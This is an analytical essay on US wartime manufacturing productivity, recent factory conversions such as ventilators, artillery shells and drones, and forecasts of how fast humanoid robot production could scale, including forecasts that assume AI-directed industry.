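Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war, even though hours per plane and per ship fell so far. Total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, and by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. Compounded, those rates put it about 11 per cent below its 1941 level in 1944 and 19 per cent below in 1945. By 1948 it had partly recovered to about 9 per cent below, an average fall of 1.4 per cent a year since 1941. Almost half of the fall to 1945 came in the last year, when the government was cancelling orders and factories were changing back to civilian goods. Field (2008), in *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth*, had found that productivity in the whole private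 economy outside farming still grew from 1941 to 1948, but more slowly than before or after.

Field (2025) sets out the method and answers critics in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. He adjusts manufacturers' value added for changes in consumer prices, then compares its growth with growth in hours worked and in capital, including government-owned factories. Capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, while output per hour hardly grew. The fall to 1948 therefore means that factories had far more equipment per worker but gained little output from it, partly because much of the equipment was specialised for weapons that nobody was ordering any more.

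The obvious objection is that consumer prices are a doubtful guide to the value of munitions, which households did not buy and which made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944. A government index compiled decades later shows defence prices falling during the war, and using it would raise estimates of both munitions output growth and productivity. Field replies that the alternatives are no sounder. Commerce Department economists during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was based on hours worked, scaled up for assumed productivity growth, so the index can't be used to test that growth.

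He accepts that the figures for the war years are less certain than the comparison between 1941 and 1948, two years when most output was civilian. The economist Robert Gordon, among others, remains unconvinced. The comparison with 1948 is good evidence that the war brought manufacturing no large lasting gain. The size of the wartime fall is much less certain, though the shortages, hoarding and stoppages of 1942 make some fall plausible.

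Overall productivity could fall even as each product took fewer hours to make, because industry was moving from goods it made well to goods it made badly. Suppose, using invented figures at constant prices, that an hour of work produces $2 worth of civilian goods throughout, while an hour on weapons produces $1 worth at first and $1.60 later. A worker who moves from civilian goods to weapons then produces less per hour, even at the later rate.

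| | Share of hours on weapons | Output per hour, civilian goods | Output per hour, weapons | Average output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mobilisation | 10 per cent | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
| At the peak | 40 per cent | $2.00 | $1.60 | $1.84 |

Weapons makers have become 60 per cent more productive and nobody has become less so, but the average has fallen by 3 per cent.

Changing from one weapon to another had a similar effect. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. The cost of the B-24 falls steadily until production stops, workers replace the special machines, and the B-29 starts at a much higher cost, which then also falls. Costs are falling almost all the time, yet the last B-29 may still represent less output per hour than the last B-24, depending on how one values the plane. On average a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and it flew further,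 carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen. If it was worth two, half of the extra cost was inflation.

Shipyards went through the same thing when they switched from the Liberty ship to its successor, the Victory ship. Some yards temporarily laid off workers while preparing for the new design, or moved them from shipbuilding to rebuilding the slipways.

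Field argues that most wartime learning applied to one product and lost its value when the United States stopped making that product, around the end of the war or soon after. He notes that this would be true even if productivity had risen during the war. Because the learning was so specific, it also limits what practice in advance can achieve. A company that had spent 1939 learning to build B-18s, the two-engine bombers the Army was then buying, would have had to learn much of the work again for the B-24.

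## Factory conversions since 2020

In 2020, car makers converted small plants to make ventilators within about a month. But a shell-body factory that the US Army ordered in 2022 had not made a usable part by March 2026. These and other recent cases show which wartime delays still occur.

| Case | Decision | First unit | Output reached | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators, General Motors and Ventec | March 2020 | April 2020 | 30,000 by about the end of August 2020 | Bought-in parts |
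| Ventilators, Ford and GE | March 2020 | April 2020 | 50,000 by about the end of August 2020 | Unclear |
| Ventilators, British consortium | March 2020 | April 2020 | About 13,400 by July 2020 | Approval, then parts |
| Artillery shells, United States | 2022 | Already in production | 36,000 a month in March 2026 (target: 100,000 by October 2025) | Forged metal bodies |
| Shell bodies, Mesquite, Texas | November 2022 | None acceptable by March 2026 | None (target: 30,000 a month) | Unproven machinery |
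| Artillery shells, France | After February 2022 | Already in production | 60,000 a year in November 2026 (target: 150,000 in 2029) | Explosive filling, machining and forging |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine | No single date | Early in the war | Over 2 million a year | Bought-in parts |
| Electric pickups, Louisville (Ford) | August 2025 | Due in 2027 | No figures yet | Not yet known |

### Ventilators

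In March 2020, hospitals expected to run out of ventilators. General Motors joined Ventec, a small ventilator maker in Washington state, and fitted out a car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to build them. The first ventilators left the plant in mid-April. The government had ordered 30,000 and received the last around the end of August, as planned.

Ford and GE Healthcare chose a simpler ventilator that ran on gas pressure, without electricity. They licensed it from Airon, a Florida company that had been making about three a day. Ford began production in April at a parts plant in Ypsilanti, the town near its wartime bomber factory, and finished 50,000 by about the end of August. The contract deadline had been mid-July.

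Neither company had to clear a car assembly line, because a ventilator is small enough to assemble at a bench and the pandemic had already stopped car production, which freed workers and floor space. Finding parts was the larger job. Ventec's ventilator contained several hundred, and General Motors used its purchasing staff to find suppliers that could make them by the thousand.

The British government appealed to manufacturers in the same month. A consortium that included Airbus, Rolls-Royce, Ford and McLaren produced two existing products, a portable ventilator from Smiths and an anaesthetic machine from Penlon that engineers adapted for intensive care. The regulator approved the Penlon machine in mid-April. By early July the consortium had delivered about 13,400 ventilators, and at its peak it made around 400 a day.

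New designs did much worse. The government cancelled BlueSky, a ventilator that Formula 1 engineers had helped develop, because it did not suit the treatment Covid patients turned out to need. Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, stopped work on its own design in late April when officials said they no longer needed it. Demand had fallen by then, so this does not prove that the machine would have failed. But companies that copied a proven product already had drawings, a parts list and test results, while designers of new machines had to produce all of these during the emergency.

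### Artillery shells in the United States

A 155-millimetre artillery shell is a much older and simpler product than a ventilator. One factory heats a block of steel, forges it into a hollow body and machines it to size. A second factory fills the body with explosive and packs the finished round, a step the Army calls loading, assembling and packing.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Army planned to raise output of 155-millimeter shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, about 2.6 times the original rate and just over a third of the target. The monthly figures come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), as quoted at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*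 (Altman, 2026).

Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspectors concluded metal bodies kept the Army from its target. The Army had counted on 30,000 bodies a month from a new factory at Mesquite, Texas, which General Dynamics owns and runs. It ordered the work in November 2022, and the factory opened 18 months later, in May 2024. New wartime aircraft plants took an average of 18 months to produce their first acceptable plane, but 40 months after the order Mesquite had made no bodies that met the specification.

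The cause was an attempt to save time by converting machinery. General Dynamics bought production equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials knew this was risky but accepted it because the machines were available and they expected adapting them to be faster than waiting for new ones. Officials in 1941 faced the same choice between reusing specialised machines and waiting for others, though a car and a tank differ much more than the two shells do.

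In ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory*, former employees said robot arms swung out of control, dropped hot steel and caught fire. They said the machine meant to stretch the steel often cracked it, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. By August 2025 General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines, and the Army halted work on two of the three production lines. The Army puts the cost at $533 million.

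General Dynamics told ProPublica that its reporting was a mischaracterisation. According to the inspectors, the company maintained that it had met or exceeded requirements, but the Army accepted the inspectors' report. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that by June 2026 General Dynamics had agreed to invest $200 million of its own money and replace the machinery, which came from the Turkish company Repkon.

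Poor management may have contributed as much as the machines did. The Army awarded the work without competition, and former officials told ProPublica that the Army had not checked the equipment properly. Officials at the older Scranton plant in Pennsylvania, which General Dynamics also ran, complained to the inspectors about the company's maintenance and timeliness. Scranton had made shell bodies on dated machinery for years, so copies of that machinery would have been much more likely to work, though slower to obtain.

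The Army has had more success with the second stage. A loading plant that opened in Kansas in April 2026 will fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity (Chambers 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). The Army spent $36 million to establish it. Another plant opened in Arkansas in 2025, and that August the Army signed a $635 million contract for a new complex at its Iowa plant (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027.

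That would not by itself bring output to 100,000 shells a month. The inspectors estimate that the three other metal-parts plants, two in Pennsylvania and one in Canada, can support only 71,000. The scarcest part limits total output, as it did with the wartime tanks. Without shell bodies from Mesquite or a replacement, almost half of the new loading capacity would go unused.

The supply of metal bodies does not fully explain output in early 2026. Task & Purpose reports that in March two factories were making enough parts for 46,000 rounds, 10,000 more than the Army finished. Some bodies may have been in transit, waiting for a loading line, or sent to foreign customers. A shortage of explosive could also explain the gap. The United States had not made TNT since the 1980s, and the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky only in November 2024. *US Army plans research center to boost explosives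 production* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Army was also planning a research and manufacturing centre to raise explosives output.

The Army's explanation was vaguer. Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reported that the Army's spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials for the delay. He also gave the current rate as 40,000 rounds a month, which is higher than the inspectors' later figure. Output may have fallen in between, or he may have been rounding up or describing capacity.

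The Army also has trouble deciding how much it needs, as it did in 1941. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). A supplier is unlikely to pay for a second forge without knowing whether orders will last as long as the forge.

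### Artillery shells in Europe

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year, and delivered about half of them on time. The European Commission then distributed about €500 million to expand ammunition production. Roughly three-quarters went to explosives and propellant powder, which the Commission evidently thought were limiting production more than shell bodies were. Its goal was the capacity to make two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Officials have usually quoted capacity rather than actual output.

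French shell production shows how more than one step can limit output at once. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that France made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes about 60,000 a year. On 12 November 2026 the government ordered an expansion of the KNDS factory at La Chapelle-Saint-Ursin to reach 150,000 a year in 2029. The expansion will add an installation for casting explosives and two more units for machining the shell bodies and fitting their metal bands.

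Just over two weeks before that order, however, the Forges de Tarbes, the only French company able to make the hollow bodies, had gone into receivership. The government is talking to four manufacturers that might take it over. If none does, the new equipment at KNDS will have no French shell bodies to work on, and foreign forges have large orders of their own.

A new plant can still go up quickly. The German arms company Rheinmetall broke ground for a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, in August 2025. The company already made ammunition on the site, and it planned to reach the full rate of 350,000 shells a year in 2027.

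### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's production of small attack drones started from almost nothing and grew much faster than shell production. The pilot of one of these "first-person-view" drones watches video from its camera and usually steers it straight into the target. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that production began in artisan workshops that at first had no ordinary factory equipment, and rose to over 2 million drones a year.

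A workshop could start easily because other companies had already done most of the manufacturing. Ukraine's attack drones use the same kinds of motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers as hobby and commercial drones, and many of these parts come from China. Workers in Ukraine assembled the parts on a light frame, installed the software and attached the explosive. They needed benches and soldering irons rather than presses and forges, so an assembler could open another workshop without waiting for special machinery. The Sten gun's designers had also planned it around equipment that industry already owned.

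The drones did not need to last either, and a fault that would be unacceptable in an airliner matters less in a machine that flies once. Builders could therefore change parts often and learn within weeks from how the drones performed at the front.

The workshops depended on the factories that made their motors and propellers. The 2 million drones were a modest addition to a world industry that Denain and Rivière put at about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. A country that wanted ten times as many would soon have to expand those factories, which would take longer than opening workshops. Because hundreds of small producers started at different times, there is no single decision date or time to full output for the drones, as there is for a factory.

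### Louisville and the robot lines

Denain and Rivière give 8 to 10 months for Ford's conversion of its 3-million-square-foot assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. This appears to be the planned length of the shutdown, not a measured time. Ford announced the project in August 2025, kept making petrol cars there until about the end of the year, and planned to launch its electric pickup in 2027. When the estimate was published in April 2026, the plant had been closed for only about four months.

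The first trucks will have taken at least 16 months from the announcement, and Ford had started designing them before that. That longer period is a better guide than the length of the shutdown to how soon a company could have a new product after deciding to make it. Ford is also changing from one vehicle to another, with its own designers and many of the same kinds of supplier.

Converting from cars to humanoid robots would be a harder test. In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, and use the space for its Optimus robot, with a long-term goal of a million robots a year. The two models sold in small numbers, so Tesla loses little by stopping them, which removes one of the main reasons for delay in 1941. But the goal is an ambition, about 60 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate were made worldwide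 in 2025, and it doesn't show how fast a car line can change.

Agility, another American robot maker, set up its RoboFab factory specifically for humanoids, with a stated goal of 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes around 150 to 500 a year, or 5 per cent of the goal at most. Weak demand probably explains much of the gap, since humanoids can't yet do much useful work and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The output of robot factories so far is therefore weak evidence of the maximum speed of a conversion.

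### Car makers and the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network

Some European companies that make cars or car parts have moved towards defence work. In February 2025 Rheinmetall announced that it would adapt its car-parts plants in Berlin and Neuss to military products. Renault confirmed in January 2026 that it would help to make drones for the French armed forces. These companies volunteered when car sales were weak, whereas Detroit's carmakers in 1940 had booming sales to protect. The announcements give starting dates, but forecasters can't time the conversions until regular deliveries begin.

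The United States is trying to arrange conversions in advance. Congress set up the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network in its annual defence act in December 2025. Commercial manufacturers would agree voluntarily to shift part of their capacity to military goods in a national emergency. A congressional supporter wrote in Breaking Defense that the network would certify companies, keep a national registry of what they can make, and pay for some of the equipment they need to adapt their lines.

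The network does not yet work as a reserve. The Department of War's *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network (CRMN)* invites manufacturers to register their interest online. Schadlow and Dressler's *New Initiatives at the DoW's Office of Industrial Base Growth*, written after the start of June 2026, still describes what the network should do "once operational". According to Manufacturing Dive, the law called for a plan within 90 days and a first certified factory by fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

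Sources disagree about its funding. Schadlow and Dressler report that Congress authorised $131 million for a pilot, but Manufacturing Dive reports that this was a House proposal and that the final law named no sum. Wanek considers $131 million too little to make a lasting difference to capacity. The Army spent four times that amount on a single factory at Mesquite.

Officials could use a registry to find factories with suitable machines, though it will need regular revision or it will go out of date, as the pre-war surveys did. A registry could also help bring in small workshops. Russell Winter, a toolmaker whom Schadlow and Dressler interviewed, estimates their utilisation at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for large manufacturers. His business matches such workshops to contracts, so he has a commercial interest in these figures, and the idle capacity is useful only where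 the machines suit the work needed. In August 2026 the government also created a Smaller War Plants Commission to support small manufacturers, according to *SBA, DOW Launch Smaller War Plants Commission* (Edwards, 2026). Its name recalls the Smaller War Plants Corporation of 1942.

Listed companies would still have to learn to make the goods, so Wanek proposes a plan for each one, covering its equipment, workers, lead times and missing materials, with exercises to test whether the plan is realistic. He would start with simple goods, such as vehicles, small-calibre ammunition and commercial drones, and use other companies as subcontractors for complex weapons. This division of work is close to the one that succeeded in the 1940s. But Winchester saved a year on the M1 rifle by making a trial quantity, and a written plan would probably save less time.

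### What has changed since the 1940s

Modern machine tools ought to make retooling faster. A computer program guides the cutter, so a machine shop can change the shape it cuts by loading another program. The shop still needs suitable cutting tools, a fixture to hold the new part, and trial runs. This saves time on many machined parts, but none of the conversions above shows how many months it takes off a whole project.

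Mesquite is the closest thing to a test of flexible automation, and it went badly. According to an Army news release that Altman quotes, the factory would make shell parts from 60 to 155 millimetres across with "minimal changeover requirements". But in forging, unlike in cutting, the shape of the dies, the force of the press and the temperature of the steel determine the part, so reprogramming a robot can't correct a press that is wrong for the job. The failure is a reason to be cautious about unproven forging lines, but it is very little evidence of how programmable lathes would perform.

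Whether the design and process had worked before seems to have mattered more in these cases than the product's complexity. The worst failure involved a steel cylinder that armies have used in much the same form for a century, while car workers produced tens of thousands of ventilators in five months. Greater complexity is also a plausible cause of delay, though these cases do not measure its effect. Modern missiles and cars have electronics that no wartime product had, and engineers have to test the software along with the parts.

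The evidence on suppliers is better, because the inspectors compared the capacity of the metal-parts plants with the Army's target and found a specific shortfall. They did not show that supply chains are longer than in the 1940s or that length causes delay. Reliance on very few suppliers may be a greater weakness than length. In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American producer of 155-millimetre shell bodies, according to ProPublica, and France has one forge. Wartime manufacturers depended on suppliers too, but they could often find another workshop to make a simple part.

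3D printing could avoid some of these suppliers because a printer builds a metal part in layers, without a die or a forging press. But the buyer has to approve the metal powder, machine settings, software and finished shape together, which can take years of testing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department began surveying about 500 manufacturers on how much this approval costs them and how long it takes.

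## Forecasts of robot production that use the wartime record

Several forecasters have asked how soon industry could make a billion humanoid robots a year. The world made about 16,000 in 2025, so output would have to grow about 60,000-fold. American production of heavy bombers, one of the country's fastest-growing products of the war, rose 263-fold in four years. Forecasters who rely on the wartime record therefore have to assume that such growth rates could last much longer than they did, or that AI would make industry grow faster.

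### Turning cars into robots by weight

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made an early forecast of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He noted that American industry had converted to military production over several years without superhuman intelligence to manage the work. He also said that factories were making hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year but more than 60 million cars. If the car industry switched to robots and kept producing the same weight of machines, he argued, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

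In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, set out the arithmetic:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots

1.7 billion × 50 per cent conversion efficiency ≈ 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that industry could reach that figure in perhaps under five years. The 50 per cent is a round allowance for what the factories would lose by changing products. On timing, he notes only that wartime car companies switched to planes and tanks in a matter of years, and he doesn't derive the five years from factory timings. Shulman's 60 million cars come to 1.1 billion robots at the same weights, with no allowance for losses. The two estimates agree because they use the same argument, so the second adds little support to the first.

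Weight is a poor guide to how much work a product takes. American car makers employed about 516,000 people in 1940 and made about 3 million cars in 1941. At roughly 3,000 pounds per car, that is about 17,000 pounds per worker. In 1943 airframe makers employed 939,000 people, and the country produced 759 million pounds of aircraft, or about 800 pounds per worker. The comparison is crude, since many of the aircraft workers were new and the two industries bought different shares of their parts from suppliers, but the gap is about twentyfold. If a robot took as much work per kilogram as a wartime plane, the world's car factories could make about 80 million robots a year instead of 1.7 billion.

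A humanoid robot is probably between a car and a plane in how hard it is to manufacture. It needs no exotic materials, but it contains dozens of motors and precision gears in an 80-kilogram body. One of Todd's readers objected that cars are simple by comparison, that robots would need long calibration, and that supplies of materials and parts limit output more often than factory capacity does. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, though this was only an opinion. Todd had also said that an input such as a particular sensor might become the bottleneck.

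Todd expects the expansion to take much longer if car factories can't be used. Tesla more than doubled its car production in many individual years, but even with a doubling every year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. At 30 per cent a year, which he treats as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, it would take about 44 years. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. That would shorten the 17 years to between two and nine, so the estimate depends heavily on this guess.

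### Tenfold growth every year

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Todd with two guesses. In the first, people run everything, but they want humanoid robots as badly as the wartime governments wanted weapons. Output grows tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. In the second, superintelligent AI directs the work and governments waive their rules. The AI designs the robots and plans the conversion in a week, and six months later the factories reach a rate of a million robots a year. Output reaches a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

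The first guess does not follow from Kokotajlo's own account of the war. After a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in one to two years early on and then roughly doubled each year. Applying that pattern to robots gives:

| Stage | Growth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 a year | Tenfold | 1 to 2 years |
| 100,000 to 1 billion a year | 13.3 doublings | 13.3 years |
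| Total | 100,000-fold | About 15 years |

Todd's five-year forecast would need the exceptional early growth to continue throughout. He accepted that wartime production had not quite sustained that growth, but argued that the first robots would sell at a profit margin of 90 per cent or more, creating huge incentives. However, aircraft output was no longer even doubling by 1943, even though the services were still short of bombers, so more demand would not have brought back tenfold growth.

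Kokotajlo's second guess relies little on the wartime record. He says SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and assumes that superintelligence would outdo Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, by at least as much as Musk outdoes a typical competitor. The comparison gives some reason to think management matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence for a 100,000-fold increase in a year because we can't infer from two rocket companies how fast an entire industry's suppliers could expand.

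### What past surges in demand suggest

Denain and Rivière made a more careful estimate for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026. They looked at six cases in which a sudden increase in demand, or "demand shock", forced manufacturers to expand. The last column shows the annual multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
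|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

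The forecast multiplies the current annual growth factor for each kind of robot by 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude synthetic rubber and drones. Output of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. A shock would raise this to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to eight months. Output of mature products such as robotic arms would double every 10 to 16 months.

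For humanoids, they assume that current growth slows to a doubling every nine months, a multiplier of about 2.5, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If a shock then hits, output three years later is

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million at the low end

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million at the high end

which they round to 10 to 30 million. Without any shock, the same trend would give about 3 million. The trend therefore multiplies output by 16 over the three years, while the acceleration taken from past shocks multiplies it by 3 to 11. The estimate depends more on the current growth of a very young industry than on the war, and Denain and Rivière themselves consider that growth unreliable.

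The tank multiplier depends heavily on which years are chosen. The figure of 4.47 is the yearly average for 1940 to 1943, when annual output rose 89-fold, from 331 to 29,497 (the cube root of 89 is 4.47). Output grew very fast for two years, then barely grew in the third, after the Army cut its orders. Over the first two years the average multiplier was 8.7, which would make the acceleration 3.4 instead of 1.7. If the plants had run at full capacity in 1943, the three-year average would have been about 6.5.

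Those early years are a better guide to what factories can do while orders keep coming, but production started from only a few hundred tanks. The figure of 331 may cover only half of 1940. If it does, doubling it lowers the three-year average to 3.5 and the acceleration to about 1.4. This one case can therefore support almost any acceleration from 1.4 to 3.4.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also worked out what would limit a real expansion. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months, but that range is based partly on the planned shutdown at Louisville, so it is probably too short for a full conversion.

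They estimate that companies would need about 110 million square feet of factory space to make 10 million humanoids a year, roughly the space of 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, assuming that it reaches 60 per cent of its goal of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab makes at most 500 a year today, and at that rate companies would need twelve times as much space. The assumption is still reasonable for a busy factory, since car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot.

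Parts are a tighter limit at first. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint of a robot needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Dividing the world's output of each part by the number in one robot gives the most humanoids that current suppliers could support:

| Part | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|
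| Planetary reducers (3 million made, 6 per robot) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (2 million made, 4 per robot) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (12 million made) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 output. It assumes every suitable reducer goes to humanoids, though other machines need them too. Robots with dexterous hands would need many more small reducers. But cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, and reducers can be made without the extremely clean factories that computer chips require.

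Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The wartime machine-tool industry is a rough comparison, since it also made precision metal goods. Its output by value grew about tenfold between a normal pre-war year and 1942, so only the lower end of their range has a precedent.

The table gives their estimates of yearly production by the end of 2030, if the shock comes at the end of 2027.

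| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Estimate from past shocks | Estimate from factories and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 15–60 million | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 150–600 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
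| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 150–600 million | None |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | None | None |

The second estimate for humanoids is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of rapid production. Producing more than 15 million a year would require everything to go unusually well. This estimate deserves more weight than the one from past shocks because it identifies the parts and buildings an expansion would need.

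Even 10 million robots a year would be only a hundredth of Todd's billion. If output kept growing 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year after 2030, it would reach a billion between about 2033 and 2035. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Their figures are therefore a baseline for AI-directed industry, and anyone who expects AI to speed up production needs to estimate the size of that effect.

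### Forecasts with AI in charge

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, makes that speed-up explicit. In its account, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where a superintelligent AI plans production and officials waive most regulations. Companies convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. That rate would be less extraordinary if many of the robots were simple, since the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

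The scenario compares this with the conversion of car factories in the Second World War, but assumes it happens about five times as fast. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that no assembly lines have converted so quickly. They argue that the AI could tell each worker by phone which piece to install while tracking every supplier's deliveries. They call the factor of five a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain about it.

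A factor of five also means little without a starting date. One-fifth of the time aircraft production took to reach its peak is about nine months if counted from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, but about five months if counted from Pearl Harbor.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, uses a smaller factor in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He cites Willow Run, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it, and says the scenario expects superintelligence to do in one year what officials of the 1940s did in three. He says he is sceptical. Ford built Willow Run from scratch, so it is also an odd precedent for converting car factories.

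*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, reaches its estimate without wartime timings, so it offers a partly independent check. In its first stage, people do physical work under AI direction. The essay estimates that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold. The tripling comes from the gap between top companies and average ones, but part of that gap probably reflects better machines, which an AI manager could not supply by giving advice.

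In the second stage, robots do the physical work too, and the essay estimates that their number would at first double in about a year. It gets there in two ways:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 worth of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of buildings and machines they used. At that rate they take about two years to produce the value of their own equipment, and AI management might halve that time or better.
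- A robot that works day and night, twice as productively as an average worker, does work worth $240,000 a year. It would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. Having to build new factories quickly stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

Both methods measure in dollars, but a dollar's worth of soap or furniture can't become part of a robot factory. The essay is a self-described rough research note, and its appendix ends with a slower estimate of "a few years".

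Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when the essay appeared. If their number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in about 13 years. But the essay predicts that robots will become cheaper as companies make more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in number. If the growth rate doubles after every three, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, and the number reaches a billion in under six years. If it doubles after every five, reaching a billion takes about eight years. The result depends heavily on this learning effect. The essay has no trustworthy data on the effect for robots and uses data from other industries.

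Shulman expects even faster growth. He notes that a factory normally pays for itself over about ten years, so doubling all industry in one year would raise the cost of capital about tenfold. He thinks lower labour costs and larger production runs would offset this, and that robot numbers would soon be doubling in months. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* also thought the growth it forecasts was too slow, saying the essay underrates superintelligence. Neither cites a measured case of an industry growing this fast.

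### Ten to twenty years from a prototype

The slowest of these estimates comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about when AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He does not think such a prototype exists yet.

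His main example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots drive along pavements. The robots worked well when he first wrote about them, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but he thinks it will take years to replace most taxi drivers, because factories and regulatory approval take time. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week might sell poorly even if a factory could make it quickly.

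Cotra replies that thousands of humanoids already exist and that they are probably limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and production would not have to start from a prototype. She also asks whether one should simply extrapolate once production is clearly doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is predictable at that stage but says that repair costs are not.

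Starship is a poor guide to how production responds to a demand shock, because its business was not very profitable and nobody urgently needed its robots. But Lee's estimate still implies fast growth. Output would have to double every 19 months to go from 16,000 robots a year to 100 million in 20 years, and every seven or eight months to reach a billion in 10 years. Kokotajlo's reading of the war implies 15 years, which is in the middle of Lee's range.

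The next table compares the forecasts with the wartime record on one scale. The multipliers for Lee assume that output starts at the 2025 level.

| Record or forecast | Growth in yearly output | Average annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft, 1940–44 | 16-fold in 4 years | 2.0 |
| American heavy bombers, 1940–44 | 263-fold in 4 years | 4.0 |
| American tanks, 1940–43 | 89-fold in 3 years | 4.5 |
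| Lee | To 100 million or 1 billion in 10 to 20 years | 1.5 to 3.0 |
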